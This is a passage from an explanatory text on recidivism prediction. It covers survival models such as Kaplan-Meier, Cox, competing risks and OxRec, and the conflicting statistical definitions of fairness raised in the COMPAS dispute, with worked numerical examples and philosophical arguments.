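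Counting the three censored people as non-reoffenders would give 4/10 = 40%, which is too low because some of them may have reoffended later. Leaving them out would give 4/7 = 57%, which is too high because it ignores the months they spent without reoffending. The processing error in the two-year COMPAS file, described earlier, raised the reoffending rate in the same way. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* suggests keeping only people assessed before a certain date, whether or not they reoffended, so that both groups have the same chance of a full follow-up.

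The Swedish study behind OxRec, *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison* (Fazel, Chang and colleagues, 2016), tested the tool on 10,226 people. Within two years of release, 1,385 had committed a violent offence that led to a conviction, 5,331 had completed the two years without one, and 3,510 were censored. Counting the censored people as non-reoffenders would give a violent reoffending rate of 14%, and leaving them out would give 21%. The study's survival estimate was 18%.

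The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that censored people have the same future risk as those who remain under observation. This is reasonable if follow-up ended because the study ended, but doubtful if people were censored because they went back to prison for breaking probation conditions, since they may have been more likely to reoffend than the others.

### The Cox model

Researchers often use the log-rank test to compare the survival curves of two groups. Each time someone reoffends, the test compares the number of reoffences in each group with the number expected if everyone still under observation had the same risk. If 60 of the 100 people still under observation belong to group 1, the expected number for that group is 0.6 when one person reoffends. The test adds up the differences between actual and expected reoffences over the whole follow-up.

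Han and colleagues used this test to compare black and white defendants with the same COMPAS risk level. Among those rated low risk, police rearrested 492 of 2,179 black defendants and 409 of 2,362 white defendants. The difference became statistically detectable about nine months after release, so a six-month study would have missed it. The gap may have begun earlier, and a larger sample might have revealed it sooner. The test found no difference among people rated medium or high risk.

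The Cox model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, estimates how characteristics affect the hazard:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(bx)

Here x is a characteristic, b is its weight and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, the hazard for someone with x = 0. With several characteristics, bx becomes a weighted sum like the one in a logistic regression. Researchers estimate b by comparing each person who reoffends with everyone else still at risk at that moment, so they don't need to assume a shape for h₀(t).

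The hazard ratio, exp(b), is the factor by which the hazard is multiplied when x increases by 1. In the low-risk COMPAS group, Han and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 1.25 for black compared with white defendants (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.43), after adjusting for other recorded characteristics. This means that, at any time after release, the estimated rearrest rate among defendants not yet rearrested was 25% higher for black defendants than for similar white defendants.

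In the model, S(t|x) = S₀(t)^exp(bx), so if 20% of the white defendants were rearrested within two years, a hazard ratio of 1.25 would put the figure for black defendants at 1 − 0.80^1.25 = 24%, an increase of about 4 percentage points, not 25. The ratio does not identify the cause of the difference. Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to housing, work and support, but also mention differences in policing.

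The Cox model assumes proportional hazards, which means the hazard ratio stays the same throughout the follow-up. This assumption does not always hold. In *Agency, Criminogenic Risk and Needs, and Recidivism*, some people on probation reoffended quickly, and reoffending became clearly more common among former prisoners than among people on probation only after about the second year. A single hazard ratio for prison compared with probation would average a small early difference and a larger later one.

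Researchers can check the assumption that hazards are proportional by plotting log(−log S(t)) for each group. If it holds, the curves stay the same vertical distance apart. They can also use Schoenfeld residuals. For each reoffence, the residual is the difference between the person's value of x and the value expected under the model, given everyone still at risk. A trend in these residuals over time means the hazard ratio is changing. Researchers can then estimate separate ratios for, say, the first year and later years.

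### Harrell's C and the time-dependent AUC

Harrell's C, also called the C-index, is the survival counterpart of the AUC. As *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) explains, it uses only comparable pairs, where the data show who reoffended first. In the ten-person example, person A reoffended before any of the other nine reoffended or reached the end of their follow-up, which makes nine comparable pairs. Person C adds seven, E five and G three, so 24 of the 45 possible pairs are comparable. B and D are not comparable with each other because nobody knows when, or whether, either reoffended.

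The person who reoffended first had the higher risk score in 17 of the 24 pairs, so Harrell's C is 17/24 = 0.71. Unlike the AUC, Harrell's C also compares reoffenders with each other, so it is higher when a tool gives higher scores to people who reoffend sooner.

The time-dependent AUC instead compares people who have reoffended by a chosen time with people who have not. At 12 months, A, C and E had reoffended, while F, G, H, I and J had not. The reoffender had the higher score in 11 of the 15 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.73. This calculation omits B and D, whose outcomes at 12 months are unknown. To correct for such gaps, researchers give more weight to people who remained under observation after others had dropped out. *Optimizing predictive performance of criminal recidivism models using registration data* (Tollenaar and van der Heijden, 2019) uses this method to compare survival models.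 Here the weights are 1 for A, 1.125 for C and 1.31 for E, and the corrected AUC is 0.71.

Neither measure tests calibration. Hartman and Richards (2026) also note in *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* that critics complain that C-indices use only the order of the scores and may barely change when researchers add a strong new predictor.

### Competing events

Some people die, leave the country, or go back to prison for another reason before they can reoffend. Statisticians call these competing events. Treating them as ordinary censoring implies that these people could still reoffend later, at the same rate as everyone else.

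Suppose 100 people leave prison. In the first year 20 reoffend, and at the end of that year the authorities deport another 20. Of the remaining 60, 15 reoffend in the second year. The actual two-year reoffending rate is 35%. If researchers treat the deported people as censored, the Kaplan-Meier method gives S = 0.80 × 45/60 = 0.60, a reoffending rate of 40%. The extra five percentage points represent the five deported people who would have reoffended if they had stayed and reoffended at the same rate as the others.

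The Aalen-Johansen method avoids this by estimating the cumulative incidence. It multiplies the second-year rate by the share of people who were still free to reoffend, then adds the first-year 20%: 20% + 60% × 15/60 = 35%. This figure is better for a probation service estimating how many new offences to expect. The 40% is closer to what a court would need when deciding whether to let someone stay in the country, if deported people would have reoffended at the same rate as those who stayed.

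An ordinary Cox model that censors competing events has the same problem when researchers convert its hazards into probabilities. The Fine-Gray model, which Jason Fine and Robert Gray published in 1999, avoids this by keeping people in the at-risk group after a competing event. In the example, the second-year rate becomes 15/80 instead of 15/60, so the overall rate is 1 − 0.80 × 65/80 = 35%, which is correct. However, the model's weights are harder to interpret. If foreigners are often deported, being foreign may appear to lower the risk of reoffending even if it has no effect on people who stay.

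Han and colleagues checked whether their result depended on treating returns to custody as censoring. When they treated these returns as competing events instead, the cumulative incidence of rearrest in the low-risk group was still up to 6.5 percentage points higher for black defendants. Different types of new crime can also be competing events. *Competing Risks Analysis on Times to Commit Crimes* (2008) applied this approach to 33,740 people released from US prisons in 1994 to study which type of crime led to their first new arrest within three years.

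### People who never reoffend

Many simple survival models imply that everyone would reoffend if researchers waited long enough. Schmidt and Witte (1987), in *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models*, developed a model for criminology that drops this assumption. It divides people into those who will eventually return to prison and those who never will:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S₁(t)

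Here p is the probability of eventually returning, and S₁(t) is the survival function for those who do. A person's characteristics can affect p and the timing separately. For example, a drug problem might make people return sooner without making them more likely to return at all. Schmidt and Witte applied the model to people released from prison and reported more accurate predictions than earlier studies.

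The model can also explain why hazards fall over time. Suppose 50 of 100 people will eventually reoffend, and each year half of those remaining in that group do so. Then 25 people reoffend in the first year, 12.5 in the second and 6.25 in the third. As a share of everyone who has not yet reoffended, this is 25%, 17% and 10%. The rate falls even though nobody's risk has changed, because the people who remain are increasingly those who were never going to reoffend. Of the people who have not reoffended after two years, 20% eventually will, compared with 50% of the original group.

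In real data, this is hard to distinguish from people gradually giving up crime. With only two years of follow-up, researchers also cannot tell someone who will never reoffend from someone who will reoffend in year six, so the estimate of p depends heavily on assumptions about what happens after the study ends.

### OxRec in Sweden and abroad

OxRec is a Cox model with published weights. Fazel and colleagues built it from national registers covering 47,326 people released from Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They developed the model on 37,100 of these people and tested it on the other 10,226, who came from different parts of the country. The outcome was the first new conviction for a violent crime, including robbery, threats and sexual offences. Follow-up lasted 3.2 years on average in the development group and ended early if the person went back to prison, died or emigrated.

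The 14 predictors cover three areas:

- **Criminal history:** length of imprisonment, a violent latest offence and earlier violent crime.
- **Social circumstances:** sex, age, immigrant status, marital status, education, employment, income and neighbourhood deprivation.
- **Health:** alcohol or drug use disorder, any mental disorder and severe mental disorder.

Some of the associations are not obvious. Shorter prison terms and not being an immigrant both predicted more violent reoffending.

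*Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for the two-year risk as 1 − 0.6775^exp(sum), where "sum" is the weighted sum of the person's risk factors. A person whose sum is 0 has a risk of 32%. Someone with twice that person's hazard has a risk of 1 − 0.6775² = 54%, and someone with half of it has a risk of 18%. The one-year formula uses 0.7992 instead of 0.6775.

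In the Swedish test group, the AUC was 0.76 for violent reoffending within two years, and Harrell's C for the model was 0.74. Predicted and actual rates agreed well, except for 18 people at very high risk whose one-year predictions were too high. With a cut-off of 20% for the two-year risk, the FPR was 30%, the FNR was 33% and the PPV was 37%. (The article's discussion gives 37% as the false positive rate, but its table of results shows that this is the PPV.)

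These error rates exclude the 3,510 censored people, which makes violent reoffending look more common than it was. With a base rate of 18% and the same FPR and FNR, the PPV would be about 33%. Fazel and colleagues warn that predictions for individuals are not accurate enough to justify preventive detention. They recommend using the tool to offer help such as addiction treatment, since 88% of the people with a predicted risk of at least 50% had an alcohol or drug use disorder.

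Researchers have since tested OxRec in three other countries:

| Country | People released | Violent outcome | Observed rate | AUC or C-index | Original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10,226 | Conviction within 2 years | 21% of those with full follow-up | 0.76 | About right |
| Netherlands | 9,072 | Conviction within 2 years | 16% | 0.68 | Too high |
| England | 1,770 | Suspicion or conviction within 2 years | 43% | 0.71 | Too low |
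| Tajikistan | 970 | Return to prison within 1 year | 15% | 0.69 | Too low |

The Dutch researchers corrected the predictions in two steps. They changed the baseline figure from 0.6775 to 0.7810, which lowered everyone's predicted risk, and multiplied the weighted sum by 0.7644, which reduced the differences between people. An original prediction of 54% would become about 34%. Neither step changes the ranking or the C-index. With a cut-off of 30%, the recalibrated tool missed 88% of violent reoffenders, and with a cut-off of 10%, it labelled 68% of non-reoffenders as at risk.

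Beaudry and colleagues found that in England, even after recalibration, the predictions were slightly too high for people at low risk and slightly too low for people at high risk. The test in Tajikistan needed a larger change. In *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2022) had to estimate new weights for length of imprisonment. In their sample, 85% of people had served at least two years, compared with 4% in Sweden, and a mass amnesty in 2019 had released many prisoners early. The new weights raised the AUC only from 0.69 to 0.70.

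The good calibration reported after these corrections is limited evidence, because the researchers measured it on the same people they had used to adjust the formula. This made close agreement between predicted and observed reoffending likely. Testing the corrected formula on people released in later years would provide stronger evidence. Dickson and colleagues plan to test the original Swedish weights in their larger English study, but their 2026 abstract contains no results.

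The Dutch probation service received OxRec free of charge, according to *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*. A later section covers the problems that followed in practice.

### What survival models add to prediction

When everyone is followed for the full period, a survival model may rank people no better than a logistic regression. The clearest direct comparison comes from medicine, where Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) predicted bloodstream infections in hospital patients. In *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, they found that, without censoring, more complex models were not much better than a yes-or-no model. They also advised against survival models that censor competing events.

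Machine learning has improved only slightly on the Cox model in most recidivism data. Tollenaar and van der Heijden compared several survival methods on Dutch conviction records, including 20,000 people for general recidivism and 20,000 for violent recidivism. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was slightly better than the Cox model. A split-population model did as well as gradient boosting for general recidivism at two years. Random survival forests, which average the predictions of many separate trees, were worse, especially over longer periods. But gradient boosting clearly outperformed the other methods on records of people released from North Carolina prisons in 1978.

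Tollenaar and van der Heijden transformed variables such as age, whose effect on reoffending does not follow a straight line, before fitting the Cox models in this study. They argue that many studies skip this step and so exaggerate the benefits of machine learning. Which model does better can also depend on the measure used. In clinical trial data, Graf and Todd (2025), in *Comparison of the Cox proportional hazards model and Random Survival Forest algorithm*, found that random survival forests usually had a higher C-index, but that the Cox model's predictions could be better calibrated.

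Survival methods have a clearer advantage when staff reassess people over time. Yukhnenko, Blackwood and colleagues (2025) developed OxMore from the records of 59,676 people in Sweden, in *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*. Each month for three years, the tool can recalculate a person's risk of reoffending in the next two years, based partly on how long they have gone without offending and on recent events such as a head injury, a psychiatric hospital stay or being assaulted.

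The researchers compared OxMore with a Cox model that used only information from the time of sentencing. On people from other parts of Sweden, OxMore raised the C-index from 0.73 to 0.75 for violent reoffending and from 0.69 to 0.72 for general reoffending. The improvement in calibration was much larger. The sentencing-only model was accurate at sentencing but increasingly overestimated people's risk as they went longer without an offence. A third model, which accounted for offence-free time but not for new events, was about as well calibrated as OxMore, so most of the improvement in calibration came from counting the time without an offence.

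Yukhnenko and colleagues removed people whose follow-up ended before the two-year prediction period was over, although survival analysis can include them. This probably made the predicted risks somewhat too high. They also did not test OxMore against tools already in use, such as OASys, which they cite as a rare example of a tool that accounts for offence-free time.

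## Definitions of group fairness and why they conflict

A tool can rank people well and correctly predict the overall rate of reoffending and still make more mistakes about one group than another. In 2016 a dispute over COMPAS showed that a tool can satisfy one reasonable definition of fairness while failing another.

### The COMPAS dispute

In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire, and the county used the resulting scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of the 400 cases they checked.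 They counted people as recidivists if arrested for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, missed court dates and crimes committed before the assessment.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1–4 labelled low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. The journalists counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies took more interest in these scores than in low ones. They had enough follow-up data for 7,214 people, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

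| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high COMPAS score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. When only high scores were counted as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and whether the person later reoffended, the journalists found that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. They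 concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. The company compared people with the same label and found that similar shares of black and white defendants reoffended. The PPVs in ProPublica's own table, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, also suggest this. Anthony Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS by checking the individual scores. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) later confirmed that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

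Both sides were right about the numbers. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had received a worrying score, while Northpointe measured how many of the people with a worrying score reoffended. The processing error described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* made the base rates and PPVs in the table too high, but it doesn't explain the gap in error rates.

### Four definitions of fairness

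In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a person reoffends, H = 1 means the person has the high-risk label, S is the person's score as a probability, and A and B are two groups. The vertical bar means "given", so P(H = 1 | A) is the probability that a member of group A gets the label.

- **Statistical parity:** P(H = 1 | A) = P(H = 1 | B). The same share of each group gets the high-risk label.
- **Predictive parity:** P(Y = 1 | H = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | H = 1, B). Among people labelled high risk, the same share of each group reoffends, so the PPVs are equal.
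- **Calibration within groups:** P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s, for every score s. Of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend.
- **Error rate balance, or equalized odds:** P(H = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(H = 1 | Y = 0, B) and P(H = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(H = 0 | Y = 1, B). People who will not reoffend are equally likely to get the label in both groups, and people who will reoffend are equally likely to escape it.

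COMPAS came close to predictive parity in Broward County but was far from error rate balance. It also failed statistical parity, since 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants had a medium or high score. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 rather than probabilities of reoffending, so researchers could test only a weaker form of calibration, in which people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, whatever that rate is.

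Calibration within groups does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a calibrated tool gives everyone a risk of either 40% or 80%, and the service labels all of them high risk. If group A has 100 people at 40% and 300 at 80%, its PPV is 70%. If group B has 300 people at 40% and 100 at 80%, its PPV is 50%. The PPVs differ because the label covers a different mix of scores in each group, even though each score means the same risk in both.

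Few researchers defend statistical parity for recidivism. Chouldechova considers it hard to justify there, and even a tool that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would fail it if one group reoffended at a higher rate. But an auditor can check it without knowing who reoffended. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it.

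Statistical parity also conflicts with error rate balance when base rates differ. If a tool has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, it labels 45% of a group with a base rate of 50% as high risk (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3). In a group with a base rate of 30%, it labels 39% as high risk (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3). These shares would be equal only if reoffenders were no more likely than other people to be labeled high risk, and then the label would not help predict reoffending.

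### Chouldechova's identity

Northpointe could not have fixed the unequal error rates while keeping the PPVs equal. Chouldechova showed why with an equation that connects the base rate to the PPV and the two error rates.

The equation rearranges the earlier formula for the PPV. With a base rate of p, correct high-risk labels make up p(1 − FNR) of the group and wrong ones make up (1 − p) × FPR. With a PPV of 0.6, 40 of every 100 labels are wrong and 60 are right, so the ratio of wrong to right labels is 40/60. In general this ratio is (1 − PPV)/PPV, which gives:

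[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for the FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p). The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher FPR. For example, suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people:

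| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and labelled high risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk, for a PPV of 0.6 | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| FPR | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

A service could lower group A's FPR to 17%, but the group's FNR or PPV would also have to change. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the FNR would rise from 40% to 74%, so the tool would miss about three-quarters of the group's reoffenders. If the FNR stayed at 40%, the PPV would have to rise to 78%, and a high-risk label would then be stronger evidence of reoffending in group A than in group B. This second option would also require a more accurate tool, not just a different cut-off.

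The COMPAS figures fit the same equation. With the same PPV and FNR as black defendants but their own lower base rate, white defendants would have had an FPR of about 27%, compared with 45% for black defendants. Their actual FPR was 23%, partly because COMPAS gave a medium or high score to a smaller share of white reoffenders than of black reoffenders.

### The theorem on risk scores

Chouldechova's result applies to labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

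1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Because the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

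p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Suppose a tool's scores are calibrated and reoffenders have an average score of 60%. The average score of people who don't reoffend must then be 40% in a group where 50% reoffend, but about 17% in a group where 30% reoffend. Both averages can be the same in the two groups only if every reoffender has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of 0%.

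Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of producing risk scores, including a judge's estimates made without a computer.

It is easy to read too much into these results. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, point out that calibrated scores can be compatible with equal error rates in the decisions based on them. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the cut-off is 40%:

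| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 500 people with an 80% risk | 320 people with a 50% risk |
| Below the cut-off | 500 people with a 20% risk | 680 people with about a 6% risk |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| FPR | 100/500 = 20% | 160/800 = 20% |
| FNR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |

The scores are calibrated and the error rates match, but the PPVs are 80% and 50%, so predictive parity fails, as it must under Chouldechova's identity. Petersen and colleagues also show that two groups with different base rates can have calibrated scores and the same AUC. They argue that a risk score is fair if it is about equally informative for each group, and they would test this by comparing calibration and ranking accuracy. They treat the fairness of decisions as a separate question because it depends on the good and bad consequences of acting on the score.

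### The argument that unequal error rates are unfair

The mathematics shows that a service usually has to choose between definitions, but not which one matters more. The case for ProPublica's choice can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A high-risk label makes a burden more likely, such as detention before trial.
2. People who are alike in the way that matters should be equally likely to bear that burden, whatever their group.
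3. What matters is whether the person would in fact reoffend.
4. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score.
5. Therefore, COMPAS was unfair to black defendants who did not reoffend.

The argument is appealing because these people, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, had done nothing to warrant higher scores than anyone else.

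Whether the label is a burden depends on how the service uses it. Chouldechova calculated the effect of a simple policy that gives the maximum sentence to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the difference in FPR multiplied by the gap between the maximum and the minimum. If the sentences were 12 and 24 months, the COMPAS error rates would make the average sentence in this group about 2.6 months longer for black defendants than for white defendants. But if the label led to a place on a helpful programme, a higher FPR would mean that more black defendants received help they did not need, which would be hard to call unfair to them.

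The third premise is the most disputed. Nobody knows who will reoffend when a judge decides, so a defender of Northpointe could reply that people are alike in the relevant way if they have the same risk, given what the court knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the principle of treating like cases alike can support either side, because it does not specify which likeness counts.

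### Error rates and the spread of risk

Suppose a service knows each person's exact risk and labels anyone with a risk of at least 40% as high risk, regardless of group. Each group has 1,000 people, each with a risk of either 20% or 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 50% risk | 500 | 200 |
| People with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| FPR | 250/650 = 38% | 100/740 = 14% |
| FNR | 100/350 = 29% | 160/260 = 62% |
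| PPV | 50% | 50% |

The error rates follow the same pattern as those for COMPAS, even though the service treated people with the same risk identically. Group A has a higher false positive rate because more of its members are above the cut-off, including many who will not reoffend.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that to find out whether a service holds two groups to the same standard, one should look at people close to the cut-off. If black defendants with a 30% risk go to jail while white defendants with the same risk go free, the standard is unequal. Their main objection to comparing error rates is that these also depend on people far from the cut-off, so a difference between groups may reflect a different spread of risk rather than a different standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

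Equalising error rates can require a different cut-off for each group, as the Broward County data show. Police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent recidivism from the data and supposed that the best cut-off for detention was a 25% risk. The best cut-offs that equalise the FPRs would then be 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The article prints these figures the other way round, but its explanation makes sense only in this order.) A court using them would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a black defendant with a 28% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups. The court would detain too many white defendants, and because most violent crime happens between people who know each other, many victims of the released black defendants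 would also be black.

Worse predictions can also equalise the FPRs. In the same data, the model ranked defendants about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually removed information about black defendants by replacing individual risks with group averages. The FPRs became equal when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. The black defendants above the cut-off were then no longer those with the highest risk.

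A harmful policy can also lower the FPR. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 black defendants who would not reoffend, an FPR of 25%. Police then start arresting black people for minor drug offences, which brings in another 100 defendants who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all. The FPR falls to 100/500, or 20%, although the arrests have made black people worse off and the court still detains the same 100 defendants.

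These examples show that unequal error rates are weak evidence of an unequal standard, but the argument relies on accurate risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest data can overstate the risk of minorities, particularly for minor offences. A single cut-off for the predicted risk of arrest would then be stricter on black defendants, because it would correspond to a lower actual risk of reoffending for them. They also accept that different cut-offs might be justified if detention did more harm to one group than to another.

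They also don't think calibration proves that a tool is fair. In their example, a bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants ignores income and credit history and scores people only by neighbourhood. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank refuses black applicants in poorer neighbourhoods who would have repaid. A prison service could do the same by accident if it left out facts that distinguish low-risk members of a group from the rest.

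### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021) argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. He looked for a predictor that everyone would accept as fair, then checked which definitions it violated.

In his example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins are weighted, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reads the label, uses that chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Suppose the rooms fill up as follows, and the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict:

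| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates statistical parity, predictive parity and error rate balance, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more errors in Room B because the coins' chances of landing heads are closer to 50% there, which makes them harder to predict. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden examined, the predictor satisfies only calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

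Under the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions at once, but the example also shows that they do not guarantee it. One way to meet all three here would be to give all 40 people a score of 50%, but that would mean ignoring the labels on the coins.

Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races, because nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being there does not affect how a coin lands. He therefore also imagines a tool that predicts real behaviour, such as reoffending, from characteristics that people may have acquired through injustice. If someone randomly divides those people between two rooms, the tool's error rates may still differ between the rooms, but the tool is not unfair to anyone because of their room. He accepts that unequal error rates can be a sign of unfairness, and that calibration alone is probably not enough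 to make a tool fair.

### Who bears the errors, and why base rates differ

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that Northpointe and ProPublica were answering different questions. Under predictive parity, a judge can decide how far to believe a high-risk label without knowing the person's race. But she holds that fairness usually concerns what the judge should do, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, the same evidence that John punched Bill may be enough for a civil court but not for a criminal one, because convicting an innocent person is worse than wrongly ordering someone to pay damages.

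Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. For COMPAS, this ratio was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. She likens the difference to a jury that convicts a black defendant if guilt is more likely than not, but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for a white defendant. She argues that courts should not apply different standards by race.

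However, the ratio can differ between groups even when the same cut-off applies to everyone. In the example with risks of 20% and 50%, it is about 1.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Hellman accepts that an unequal ratio is only a reason to suspect unfairness. The data might be biased, or the tool might be adding to an earlier injustice.

This second possibility can arise even when the data are accurate. If discrimination in housing, schools and jobs has made one group more likely to reoffend, even an accurate tool will recommend detaining more of its members. They are then harmed first by the discrimination and again by a decision based on its effects. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination contributed to the different rates, but reply that this does not make the risk estimates wrong or show that changing them would lead to better decisions. The dispute can therefore continue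 even if both sides accept the estimates, because it is about whether a court may act on them.

Several philosophers object that Hedden's coin example leaves history out of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Grant that poor people who are unlikely to reoffend have trouble showing it, because they share an address and other risk factors with people who are more likely to. Nobody in Hedden's example has this problem, since everything relevant is on each coin's label. Lazar and Stone argue that a tool is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without making it unreasonably worse for others. By this standard, the small difference in AUC between black and white defendants in Broward County would count in the tool's favour.

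*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares an algorithm that predicts crime with one that relies on cameras. Both have unequal error rates across racial groups, but people have different moral intuitions about them, and comparing error rates cannot explain why. *People are not coins* (2022) also replies to Hedden, arguing that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness rules.

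Other critics question calibration, the one criterion that Hedden kept. Hu argues that a score calibrated for black and white people will not be calibrated for every other group they belong to, unless it is perfect. A score of 60% might be right for black defendants as a whole but too high for black women and too low for black men. The same score would then mean different things for different people, which calibration was meant to prevent. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people do not usually think a hiring procedure is unfairly biased just because it is not calibrated, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently.

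The coin example shows that unequal error rates alone do not prove a tool unfair. It does not show that COMPAS is fair, because race, unlike the room in the example, can affect both a person's risk factors and their chance of arrest. An auditor who finds unequal error rates still has to check whether the outcome data are biased, whether the tool omits useful information about one group, and what happens to people who score high.

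The best remedy may also be to change something other than the formula. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes instead of creating a complicated system of exemptions. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate score but use it to offer support instead of detention. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best vaguely connected to what happens to people, and that researchers need to study the institutions that use the algorithms.

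### Sex, age and nationality as inputs

Some tools use group membership directly. RisCanvi's older formulas can use sex, age and nationality, and OxRec uses sex, age and immigrant status. The COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race. Leaving out a characteristic doesn't make the results equal across groups, so whether a tool should use it is a separate question from whether the tool's error rates are equal.

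The case for including sex is that women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Broward County used the same COMPAS test for both sexes, although Northpointe offered a separate one for women. In the county's data, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. ProPublica found a similar gap in the high-risk category, where 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years.

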